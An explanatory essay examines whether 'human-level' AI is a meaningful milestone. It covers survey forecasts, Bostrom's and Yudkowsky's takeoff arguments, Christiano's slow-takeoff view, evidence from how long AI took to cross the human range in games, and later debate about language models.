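# Arguments Against "Human-Level" as a Milestone for AI

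## What "human-level" means and why it serves as a milestone

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people at the work and thinking that people can do. The goal is nearly as old as the field. In 1960 Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do", as Henshall recounts in *When Might AI Outsmart Us?* (2024). Forecasters have been predicting when it will happen ever since. Critics of this milestone argue that humans fill only a narrow band of possible intelligence, that there is no reason for AI progress to stop within that band, and that AI abilities are too uneven to have a single level.

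Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 article on military technologies, and around 2007 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made it the counterpart of "narrow" AI, such as a program that only plays chess. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a term from surveys of AI researchers, the largest of which defines it as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, unaided. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and takeoff speed is how long that transition takes. Many timelines end at the human level and takeoff begins there, so both are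 vague if the human level is vaguely defined.

### Which humans, which tasks, at what cost

"Human-level" can mean matching the median adult, a trained professional or the best person in the world, and years of progress may separate the three. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the reference point. It takes ten cognitive domains from a standard psychological theory of human ability, adapts existing tests to AI, and sets the human level at 100%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead defined several levels, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes. A "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th, a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Any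 of the first three levels could arguably be called "human-level".

In *Do we already have AGI?* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, favors comparing AI with skilled people. He argues that beating a randomly chosen person is not very interesting, because employers hire specialists. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose definitions Todd quotes, sets a higher bar with "top-human-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group also defines superintelligence relative to humans, requiring the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans to be at least twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

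The choice of tasks matters as much. "Every task" includes surgery and wiring a house, while "every cognitive task" leaves out physical work. OpenAI's definition of AGI requires only that systems outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". When Müller and Bostrom surveyed researchers for *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), HLMI meant a machine that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. The later surveys use the same term for a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

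Cost is the condition people most often leave unstated. AI Impacts (2014), a project that studies the future of AI, asked whether a system that reproduces human behavior for ten billion dollars a year counts as human-level, or whether it has to be human-priced. Katja Grace, who led the project's survey work, proposed a clumsier but clearer label in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015). She included "at least" because an AI with every human skill would far exceed people in some of them, such as arithmetic. Speed complicates the term further. The baseline picture of superintelligence in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* includes greater skill as well as large numbers of AGIs running at 100 times human speed. On that picture, a machine that thinks no better than a person, but much faster and in many copies, is already part of the way to superintelligence.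 Human ability also depends on tools. As a reader commented under Todd's essay, a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and more capable again with mathematical software.

### How the wording changes the date

The best evidence that these choices matter comes from an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025). The 2,778 respondents had all recently published at leading AI venues. AI Impacts randomly assigned them to give dates for one of two milestones. The first was HLMI, when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second was "full automation of labor", when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

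The 1,714 answers about tasks gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. The 774 answers about occupations gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2116, 69 years later. To calculate these dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to the three pairs of a year and a probability that each respondent supplied, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average crossed 50%. People often call the dates medians, although they come from an average of the curves.

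Any gap in this direction is strange, because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too, so the second date should be no later than the first. Yet the gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in the 2022 one, so it isn't limited to one sample. Slow adoption by employers can't explain it, at least if respondents read the instructions, because both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues at the research organization RAND (2026), nonetheless describes full automation as requiring economic deployment, and some respondents may have made the same mistake.

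Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they mention two differences besides the definitions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And the people who answered about occupations first had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then to think of a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking of a job that is hard to automate may well lead people to give a later final date. A separate calculation suggests that the later date is the outlier. The researchers also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own subfield had covered since they joined it. Extending that rate forward gave a median of 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation.

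Even with the same definition, the form of the question had a large effect. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

None of these dates is a current forecast. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that almost everyone, including AI experts, had underestimated progress. Newer forecasts use yet other definitions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a poll of the institute's expert panel from April and May 2026. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports the timelines of participants in the project's forecasting survey for 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November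 2026, gives the forecasts of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, also of AI Futures Project.

| Target | Which humans | Which tasks | Cost | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | human workers | every task | below human cost | 50% by 2047 |
| Full automation of labor (Grace and colleagues) | human workers | every occupation | below human cost | 50% by 2116 |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 90th-percentile professional | at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | at most 5 times human cost | median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
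| HLMI (AI Futures Project) | humans | every cognitive task | not stated | median 2030 |
| TED-AI (Lifland and colleagues) | top experts | virtually all tasks | not stated | 35–65% before 2028 |

The differences down the last column don't measure the effect of wording alone, since the forecasters and dates changed too. Although it is older, the 2023 survey remains more useful evidence on this point because its respondents came from the same population and answered in the same month.

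The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 figure needs interpretation even though its definition of AGI is careful. Its panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so the forecast is about opinion as well as machines. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that happening before 2100, and the 2050 date assumes that it does. Without that assumption, a rough calculation that treats the median answers as one person's puts the even-odds date somewhere between 2050 and 2065. The main text sets the bar at the 90th percentile, but a footnote on the same page sets it higher, describing a system that outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

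### The case for the milestone

Todd's essay gives the best reason to keep the phrase "human-level" despite these problems. He grants that generality and skill both come in degrees, and that any threshold for calling AI "general" is arbitrary, but he thinks the effects of AI change in kind around the human level. An AI with narrower abilities than a person remains a tool that makes its user more productive, as earlier machines did, but the user has to supply what it lacks. An AI that can do almost everything a person can do could act as an independent agent, and adding more of it would be like adding workers, or even a new species. Economic growth stayed at about 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, computers and the internet. Todd argues that AGI could raise that rate and, since it could also do AI research, might fit 100 years of scientific progress into 10. He lists human disempowerment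 among the possible results.

Suppose machines do a share *f* of the work in some process instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace. The whole process then runs 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, a formula known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law. The process runs ten times as fast when *f* is 90% and a hundred times as fast when it is 99%, but human hours still limit output in both cases. Automating the last human task removes that limit, which no improvement on the tasks already automated can do. Output then depends on how many machines one can build and run.

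The formula also lends some support to the critics. Automating 99% of the work in research or manufacturing would speed it up a hundredfold, which would be an enormous change even though people were still indispensable. Firms can also rearrange work so that it needs less of whatever machines do badly. Todd accepts much of this. He would prefer that people replace "AGI" with something more precise, such as AI that automates coding, AI research, or most remote work. He expects AI might automate AI research before it can do most other jobs, in which case an acceleration could begin with a system well short of human level in other fields.

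His defense also works only for one version of the milestone, in which an AI matches skilled workers at nearly all tasks for close to a human wage. The comparison has to be with skilled workers because they are the people an AI would replace. An AI that can't do nearly all the tasks is still a tool, and a perfect substitute for an office worker would replace nobody if it cost ten billion dollars a year. Several popular definitions lack one or more of these conditions. For instance, a score of 100% on the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues would show that an AI has the cognitive range of a well-educated adult, but not what it costs.

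Another difficulty is that the change Todd describes depends on AI workers being in use, and a timeline for the first human-level system doesn't give that date. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it starts to measurably affect society. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI will probably spread faster, since software needs no new wiring and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

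### Natural and stable

Disputes about the milestone often conflate two questions. One is whether the human level is *natural*, meaning that it marks a real boundary, either in what AI can do or in what happens as a result. The other is whether it is *stable*, meaning that AI would stay near it for long. Either can be true without the other. The speed of sound is a natural boundary for aircraft because air behaves differently there, but nothing keeps a supersonic jet near that speed. AI might stay near human performance for decades because further progress was expensive, even if that level had no special importance.

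The two claims also have different practical consequences. If the human level isn't natural, a timeline may accurately predict when AI will reach it, even though nothing in particular happens on that date. If it isn't stable, takeoff will be fast, and anyone planning for a world of human-level AI is planning for a short period.

Todd's case addresses only the part of the first question that concerns effects. It doesn't show that abilities arrive together at some recognizable point, and AI's uneven abilities put that in doubt. His case also counts against the milestone on the second question, whether AI would stay at human level. If human-level AI matters largely because it could do AI research, it would soon be improving its successors, so a stronger argument for the milestone gives us less reason to expect AI to remain there.

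AI researchers were less sure of that in 2023. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 282 of them answered a question that assumed HLMI exists and asked how soon machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and 60% within thirty, which suggests a period of many years near human level. But the answers are weaker evidence than they look, because HLMI in this survey already beats every human worker at every task, so the question starts above parity, and "vastly better" could mean vastly cheaper. Those who believe that the whole range of human ability is narrow expect the period near human level to be much shorter.

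## The argument that AI will pass through a narrow human range without stopping

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave the best-known illustration of a narrow human range. *My Childhood Role Model* (Yudkowsky, 2008) contrasts two scales of intelligence. The first runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky thinks people use this scale in everyday life because they deal socially only with other humans. The second scale places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near its left end and continues to the right, toward greater intelligence.

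Yudkowsky puts the village idiot so close to Einstein mainly because their brains share a design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them may be minor adjustments. The village idiot and a chimpanzee differ far more. Yudkowsky adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the village idiot from Einstein.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, saw the drawing at the 2006 Singularity Summit and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". The two may have had different measures in mind. Yudkowsky's distances stand for differences in brain design, and Einstein's brain has nearly the same design as anyone else's. Hofstadter has a good case if distance stands for achievement in physics, since no number of village idiots would have produced general relativity.

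### Three claims in one drawing

The drawing combines three claims: human brains differ little in design, intelligence far beyond Einstein's is possible, and AI will cross the human range quickly. Yudkowsky's essay argues for the first two, but the third is an inference that the drawing suggests.

The first claim is probably right, but the list of shared brain parts is weak evidence for it. Mice also have a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so the same reasoning would place a mouse's intelligence close to Einstein's. Ancestry is better evidence, because all living people belong to one young species, while the human and chimpanzee lines separated millions of years ago.

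To support the second claim, Yudkowsky argues that the brain is poorly suited to intellectual work. It has trillions of synapses, yet multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes a person's full concentration. Evolution shaped it for hunting and for arguing over how to divide the meat, and he finds it amazing that Einstein could do physics with it. The minds he places at the far right of the scale, such as a computer the size of a planet, come from science fiction, and he concedes that reasoning from them is a fallacy. The brain's known limits are better evidence because they make it likely that better minds are possible, though they don't show how much better those minds could be.

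Even if both claims are true, the third doesn't follow. How long AI takes to cross the human range depends on how much work that requires and how fast developers can do it. A small difference in brain design might be very hard to engineer. Room above a level doesn't ensure a quick passage through it either. Temperatures go up to millions of degrees, but a kettle of water stays at 100°C until it boils dry. AI could similarly stall in the human range if its developers relied on imitating people and ran out of examples to imitate.

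The third claim could also be true if Hofstadter were right about achievement. If a minor difference in the brain separates Einstein from the village idiot, a minor improvement to an AI might carry it across an enormous range of achievement.

### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this inference an explicit argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), which compares AI progress to a railway journey on which superhuman intelligence is the next stop after human level. "The train might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station," he writes, and it is "likely to swoosh right by". He argues that superhuman intelligence is probably only a short step further, and that progress probably won't slow down when AI reaches human level.

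Bostrom then quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could set off an "intelligence explosion". But Good starts with a machine already far above human level, so his argument doesn't show how quickly AI would get there from human level, which is the question at issue.

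Bostrom's case that AI can go beyond human level rests largely on the advantages of digital hardware and software. According to the summary in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), people can copy and edit a digital mind and easily expand its memory and processing power. A human expert takes decades to train and can't be copied, and the skull limits the size of the brain. With enough computers, people could soon run thousands of copies of an AI that matched one expert.

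For the speed of the passage, Bostrom uses a simple model, which Katja Grace sets out in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a guide to his fourth chapter:

*rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the effort put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort each gain takes. The equation is true by definition, so any prediction has to come from claims about how the two quantities will change.

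Bostrom expects optimization power to rise in two stages. Human-level AI would first attract more money and researchers. Later the system would reach what he calls the crossover, after which its own work would drive most of its improvement. He thinks recalcitrance could well fall at the same time. One last insight might make everything else work, the system might quickly read everything on the internet, or its owners might buy much more hardware. He concludes that the takeoff will likely last minutes to days, or months to years, but he doesn't rule out decades or centuries.

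### A worked case

Suppose recalcitrance stays constant, a system has an ability of 100 points when it reaches human level, and its developers can add 10 points a year. The developers alone would need 90 years to bring it to 1,000. Now suppose that at 100 points the system starts contributing as much effort as all its developers together, and that its contribution grows in proportion to its ability. Progress would double to 20 points a year, then rise to 30 points a year when the system reaches 200 and 110 points a year when it reaches 1,000.

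| As ability doubles, recalcitrance | Years from 100 to 110 | Years from 100 to 300 | Years from 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| halves | 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| stays the same | 0.5 | 7 | 17 |
| doubles | 0.5 | 13 | 73 |

The AI contributes to its own improvement in every row, but it takes 12 times as long to reach 1,000 in the last row as in the first. The time it takes to cross the human range also depends on how wide that range is. If the village idiot is at 100 and Einstein at 110, the AI passes Einstein in about six months, however recalcitrance changes. If Einstein is at 300, it takes between 4 and 13 years. We can't tell from Yudkowsky's drawing which width is right, because it doesn't measure distance in units of research effort.

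The starting pace is also an assumption. If the developers could add 100 points a year on their own, every duration in the table would be a tenth as long.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) approached the same problem using *k*, which in nuclear physics is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron in a reactor. For AI, *k* can be thought of as the further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. If *k* is 0.5, one unit leads to another half, then a quarter, and so on, and improvement levels off at a total of two units. If *k* stays above 1, each round of improvement is larger than the last.

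Yudkowsky gives arguments for both outcomes. Many computing problems need exponentially more computation for linear gains in performance, which suggests a low *k*. But evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that gains in intelligence don't get drastically harder. He acknowledges that nobody understands thinking well enough to calculate *k* as physicists can for uranium.

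### From "no ceiling" to "a fast passage"

Two premises are enough to show that human level isn't a ceiling. The brain has to fall well short of the best possible problem-solver, and developers have to be able to keep improving machines once they match it. A fast passage needs several more:

- AI does a large share of AI research at human level or soon after.
- Recalcitrance doesn't rise so quickly that it cancels out the extra effort.
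- Slower parts of the work, such as running experiments and making chips, don't hold up the rest.
- The human range is narrow when measured by the research effort needed to cross it.

The first two premises are hard to reject, although Brundage quotes a doubt about them from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Bengio suggested that AI research might one day hit a "wall" of growing complexity that human intelligence may face too. That could explain why whales and elephants, with brains larger than ours, aren't superintelligent. But for the wall to stop AI at human level, the human brain would have to be close to it already. That would be a surprising coincidence, since the size of the birth canal and the energy available from food limit brains but not data centers.

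The premises about speed are more doubtful. Grace broke Bostrom's argument into ten steps and didn't think it held. She thought the most controversial step was the assumption that rapid progress before the crossover would either become explosive by itself or mean that the crossover was near. She also looked for evidence that more money speeds up a technology's progress. Funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, but she found "surprisingly little relationship" between it and measures of progress. That is only one example, though she chose it before she knew the result.

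The possible falls in recalcitrance may come before AI reaches human level. A commenter on Grace's guide asked why an AI that could read very fast wouldn't have read most of the internet by then. This is largely what happened with language models. Their developers trained them on huge amounts of internet text while they were still well below human level, so reading the internet can't give them a sudden boost later.

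Grace illustrated the crossover with Google, whose staff use its search engine in their work. If they spent 0.5% of their time searching, a 10% faster search engine would save them only about 0.05% of their time. The evidence that AI can do much of the research has become stronger since Bostrom wrote. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). If recalcitrance hasn't changed, doubling the rate takes twice the optimization power. On a literal reading of Bostrom's model, AI would be supplying nearly half of the total, which is close to the crossover.

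That reading may be too literal, because the model adds human and machine effort as if either could replace the other. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says AI models can't yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding. If people do steps that AI can't, removing those people would stop the work rather than halve its speed. The time they spend on those steps would still limit the pace, as in Amdahl's law.

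### Davis's objections

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, accepts in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014) that the gap in intelligence between the village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the gap between a person and a mouse. But he denies that this tells us how long AI will take to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's. He argues that scientists know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the thinking all people share, because exceptional minds are rare. Getting AI from the village idiot's level to Einstein's could therefore be harder than getting it to the village idiot's level in the first place.

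This objection is strong if researchers design AI by copying what they understand about human thought. It is weaker for machine learning, in which developers train a system to perform well without first working out how people do it. Chess programs overtook grandmasters even though nobody had explained a grandmaster's intuition. Rarity could still matter when a system learns from human examples, because the best work is a small part of what people have written. It matters less when a computer can check the answer and the system can improve by trial and error.

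Davis also disputes that making a human-level machine faster would make it superintelligent. He argues that if machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do anything B can, given ten times as long. He is right that speed alone doesn't extend what a machine can eventually do. But takeoff concerns how soon improvements arrive, and a machine that did ten years of AI research in one year would bring the next improvement nine years sooner. Speed helps less when research has to wait for something else. Grace's guide mentions a version of this objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, who expects slower processes to limit the progress that comes from faster thinking.

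Davis's broadest complaint is that Bostrom treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with a single value. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that Bostrom never says intelligence can be infinite. The complaint about a single value is more serious for the argument about speed, because an equation for the growth of intelligence has to represent it as one number. Davis thinks that without this simplification there is much less reason to expect a quick passage from human to superhuman intelligence. A system might improve rapidly at mathematics but barely at running a company, and then no single rate would describe its progress.

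### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doesn't expect AI to stop at human level either. He disagrees with Yudkowsky mostly about what happens beforehand. He expects merely very powerful AI to transform the economy for years before anything much stronger arrives. Inferior versions of a technology are usually easier to build than the finished one, and he thinks an inferior version of AGI would have almost as large an effect.

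In 2018, Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes this definition in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the recent pace, doubling takes 23 years, so even a slow takeoff by this definition would bring the fastest growth in history. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

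*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how quickly AI could arrive and still pass the test for a slow takeoff. Suppose AI can fully replace human workers and its output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much. Four years before that year began, AI produced only about 1% as much as people. Total output about doubled over those four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced half as much as people. Total output would have risen by only about half over the previous four years, ignoring growth in human output, so the takeoff would count as fast.

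Christiano thinks the best argument against him is the one in Yudkowsky's drawing. Small changes between chimpanzees and humans had enormous effects, so an AI slightly below human level might be nearly useless, as a chimpanzee would be in an office. He replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or run an economy, whereas AI companies do select their systems for usefulness. Businesses use AI that is still short of human level in many respects, which supports his reply. A weakness of his test is that adoption takes time, so AI could pass human level well before the effect appeared in world output.

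AI could also approach human level gradually and still pass through it quickly. Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Christiano's view therefore gives little support for treating human level as a milestone. If he is right, much of the economic change happens before AI reaches it.

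All these arguments concern what would happen if developers kept improving AI, but governments or companies could stop or slow that work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), for example, proposed limiting the speed of AI self-improvement and recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the 60-day wait in AI Futures Project's takeoff model and found that it delayed superintelligence by about four months, because research would continue with the best AI model already in use.

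## How long AI has taken to cross the human range

Chess programs took about forty years to improve from an Elo rating of 1300 to 2800, roughly from a casual player's strength to a world champion's. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* uses chess as one of five cases to compare the view that human intelligence spans a narrow range with the history of machines at tasks that people also do. If the range were as narrow as in Yudkowsky's drawing, which puts the village idiot right beside Einstein, one would expect programs to improve quickly from weak player to champion.

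### Games

| Game | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | respectable amateur (1952) | win over the second-highest-rated player ever (1994) | about 40 years |
| Chess | 1300 Elo | 2800 Elo | about 40 years |
| Go | beginner | near the top professionals | about 25 years |
| Backgammon | beginner | champion | about 20 years |
| *Jeopardy!* | lower-ranking champion | win over the best player (2011) | 2–3 years |

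The *Jeopardy!* row covers only the top of the range, and AI Impacts guessed that crossing the whole range would have taken at least a decade. The backgammon figure comes from *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015). Grace inferred that general AI would also take some time to get from minimum-wage work to AI research. She argued that if many skills each cross the human range gradually and at different times, their combination won't cross it much faster.

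These cases, mostly board games, are subject to a selection effect. People hold contests against machines only where both sides have a chance, as a reader called alexsloat commented under an essay on Grace's data. Nobody charted computers' progress through the human range in arithmetic because the first electronic computers were already beyond it. Grace acknowledged that machines took years rather than decades to cross the range in arithmetic, some narrow perceptual tasks and easy board games.

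Progress in Go also sped up after decades of gradual improvement. When Grace wrote, Go programs were still below the best professionals. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game, but in March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. AlphaGo had learned which moves were worth considering, whereas older programs relied much more on searching through possible continuations. How long AI takes to cross the human range therefore depends on the method as well as on the width of the range.

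Grace roughly estimated how much the method might matter. Chess programs gained only 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubled. For people, she combined the correlation between brain size and intelligence with a guess at how intelligence affects chess skill, and got about 300 points per doubling of brain size. If hardware doubles every two years, the climb from 1300 to 2800 takes 50 years at 60 points per doubling and 10 years at 300. Grace called each of the correlations problematic, but the estimate gives a reason to think an AI that thought more like a person might cross the range faster than chess programs did.

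### Why similar brains perform so differently

Moving AI from a weak chess player's level to a champion's takes a lot of work, which is surprising if human brains are so alike. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace 2015) answers that the smartest people may have better copies of the same brain design, rather than a better design.

Her explanation relies on mutational load, the stock of harmful mutations that a population carries. Each generation adds new ones, and natural selection removes them, the most harmful ones fastest. The two processes balance at a level that depends on the mutation rate, the average harm per mutation and the strength of selection. If many of these mutations affect thinking, people will differ in intelligence because they carry different ones. This would happen whether better brains were easy or hard to design, so the small differences between people's brains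 are weak evidence of how hard it is to improve an AI.

Grace compares the situation to a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Repairing one might take an afternoon. Someone whose first homemade car goes two miles per hour can't conclude that turning it into a rocket car would also take an afternoon, because the broken rocket car, unlike the homemade car, already contains nearly all the design work. A developer whose AI performs like a cognitively impaired person is in the same position as the amateur car builder.

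A commenter asked whether computers, too, might quickly become better copies of one design. Grace replied that the best existing AI is by definition the best anyone has designed, and that it would be strange for a well-funded field to have a good design but only broken copies of it. Language models have since made that less strange. Training existing kinds of models to reason at length before answering produced large gains in mathematics within months, which looks more like fixing a flaw in an existing design than inventing a new one.

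Mutational load weakens the argument from similar brains, but it doesn't show that the human range is wide. To show that, Grace needs records of how long AI has actually taken to cross it. She also allows that human variation would be informative if the harm from a typical mutation happened to match the difficulty of designing a small improvement.

Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) tries to reconcile Grace's data with Yudkowsky's drawing, which Alexander had previously found convincing. He thinks mutational load leaves too much unexplained, since the gap between a mouse and an average person should still be much larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. He considers several other possible explanations, including that machines spend a long time "in the human range" only because their superhuman and subhuman skills average out there.

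One of his suggestions is that brains evolved for other work and can play chess only by a laborious workaround. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only *Minecraft*. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of *Minecraft* blocks, but it performs only a few operations a second, however fast the computer is. Bad chess players may be using their brains about as inefficiently, and good ones may have found a way to use more of their brains' computing power.

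This helps to explain the chess data. Mice can't play at all, and the worst human players are nearly as bad as the rules allow, so the human range takes up almost the whole scale below the champions. Chess programs therefore had to spend most of their history in that range. Alexander's own counterexample is driving, which uses abilities that brains did evolve for, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

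Alexander ends up taking seriously the idea that the human range is enormous. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that started at zero and gained four points a year would reach the chimpanzee in five years and need another 45 to reach Einstein. But evolution produced that range in a short time, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design exists. Alexander compares this to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding hydrogen.

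### Narrow on what scale

Alexander checked his guess against the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5.

| Step | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse to chimpanzee | 2 | 5 |
| Chimpanzee to human | 5 | 3 |

The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if we subtract, but smaller if we divide, and nothing in the numbers favors either method. The choice also affects how wide the human range looks. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ran from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimeters, while chimpanzee brains reach about 500. The difference between the largest and smallest human brains is 450 cubic centimeters, not far short of the 550 between the smallest human brain and a large chimpanzee's. The human range looks much narrower in ratios, because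 the largest human brain is 1.4 times the size of the smallest, which is 2.1 times the size of a large chimpanzee's.

Replacing brain size with a test of ability doesn't solve the problem. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, argues that benchmark scores can usually show which of two systems is better but not by how much. Someone who gets six questions right out of ten isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who gets four. Statistical indexes that combine many benchmarks have regular intervals, but those intervals come from an assumption about how ability turns into correct answers.

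Chess is one of the few activities with a defensible scale, but even there the same history can look gradual or sudden. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so every 120 points doubles a player's odds against any given opponent. On a graph of Elo, forty years of steady progress from 1300 to 2800 is a straight line of about 38 points a year, which looks like a slow climb through the human range. Over the same period the program's winning odds grow about 5,600-fold, with half of that increase in the last three years or so, so a graph of the odds looks almost flat for decades and then rises steeply.

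No one has justified a scale for comparing the intelligence of mice, village idiots and Einstein, so the time AI took to cross the human range is safer evidence than the width of that range. Calculating the time requires only the dates when machines passed a weak human performer and a strong one, which means ranking the performers but not measuring the gap between them. However, the time also depends on how much money and talent people devoted to the problem in those years.

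### Yudkowsky's concession

Language models provided the first test on something broader than a game. In 2025 an X user wrote that recent years had shown that the idea of a "tiny gap" between the village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". But he pointed out that the crossing had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He also said he had won a bet on the matter, apparently the one with Christiano about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

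Seven percent of 75 years is a little over five years. Whether that is a small share depends on the starting date. Most of those 75 years went into methods that contributed little to language models. If we count from OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018, five years would be most of the period.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who used to work at MIRI, replied that he had long considered the drawing the most obvious case in which Yudkowsky and his colleagues were badly wrong about AI, and that they had never publicly reckoned with it. Adam Scholl objected that the 2008 essay was about how much room there is above Einstein, which recent AI progress hadn't tested. Shlegeris at first withdrew the criticism as sloppy. Yudkowsky then said that Shlegeris had understood him correctly, and acknowledged having been wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent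 Einstein.

They still disagreed about what would count as a short time. Shlegeris wrote that ten years is short on a cosmic scale, but that while at MIRI he had understood the prediction to be that AI would go from almost useless at intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. Yudkowsky's writing from the time supports this reading, since it defined a "fast" gain in capability as one lasting weeks or hours rather than years. However, that definition concerned AI that improves itself, which the models of 2020 to 2025 mostly didn't do.

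Thane Ruthenis, another participant, defended the drawing by attributing the slowdown to the training method. The internet has plenty of text by ordinary people, so a model learning to imitate it goes from random output to roughly ordinary human performance in months. To improve further, it needs better examples, which developers have to laboriously find or create. A system that learned in some other way might not slow down near human level.

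Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that there had been a slowdown. He noted that measures such as the length of task a model can complete had risen at a steady or slightly faster rate after developers stopped relying mainly on larger amounts of text. Ruthenis answered that he was comparing two different things: what a single training run achieves automatically, and the years of human research needed to make the next model better. Both can be right, because progress from one model to the next may be smooth even though each new model gains most of its final ability by imitation.

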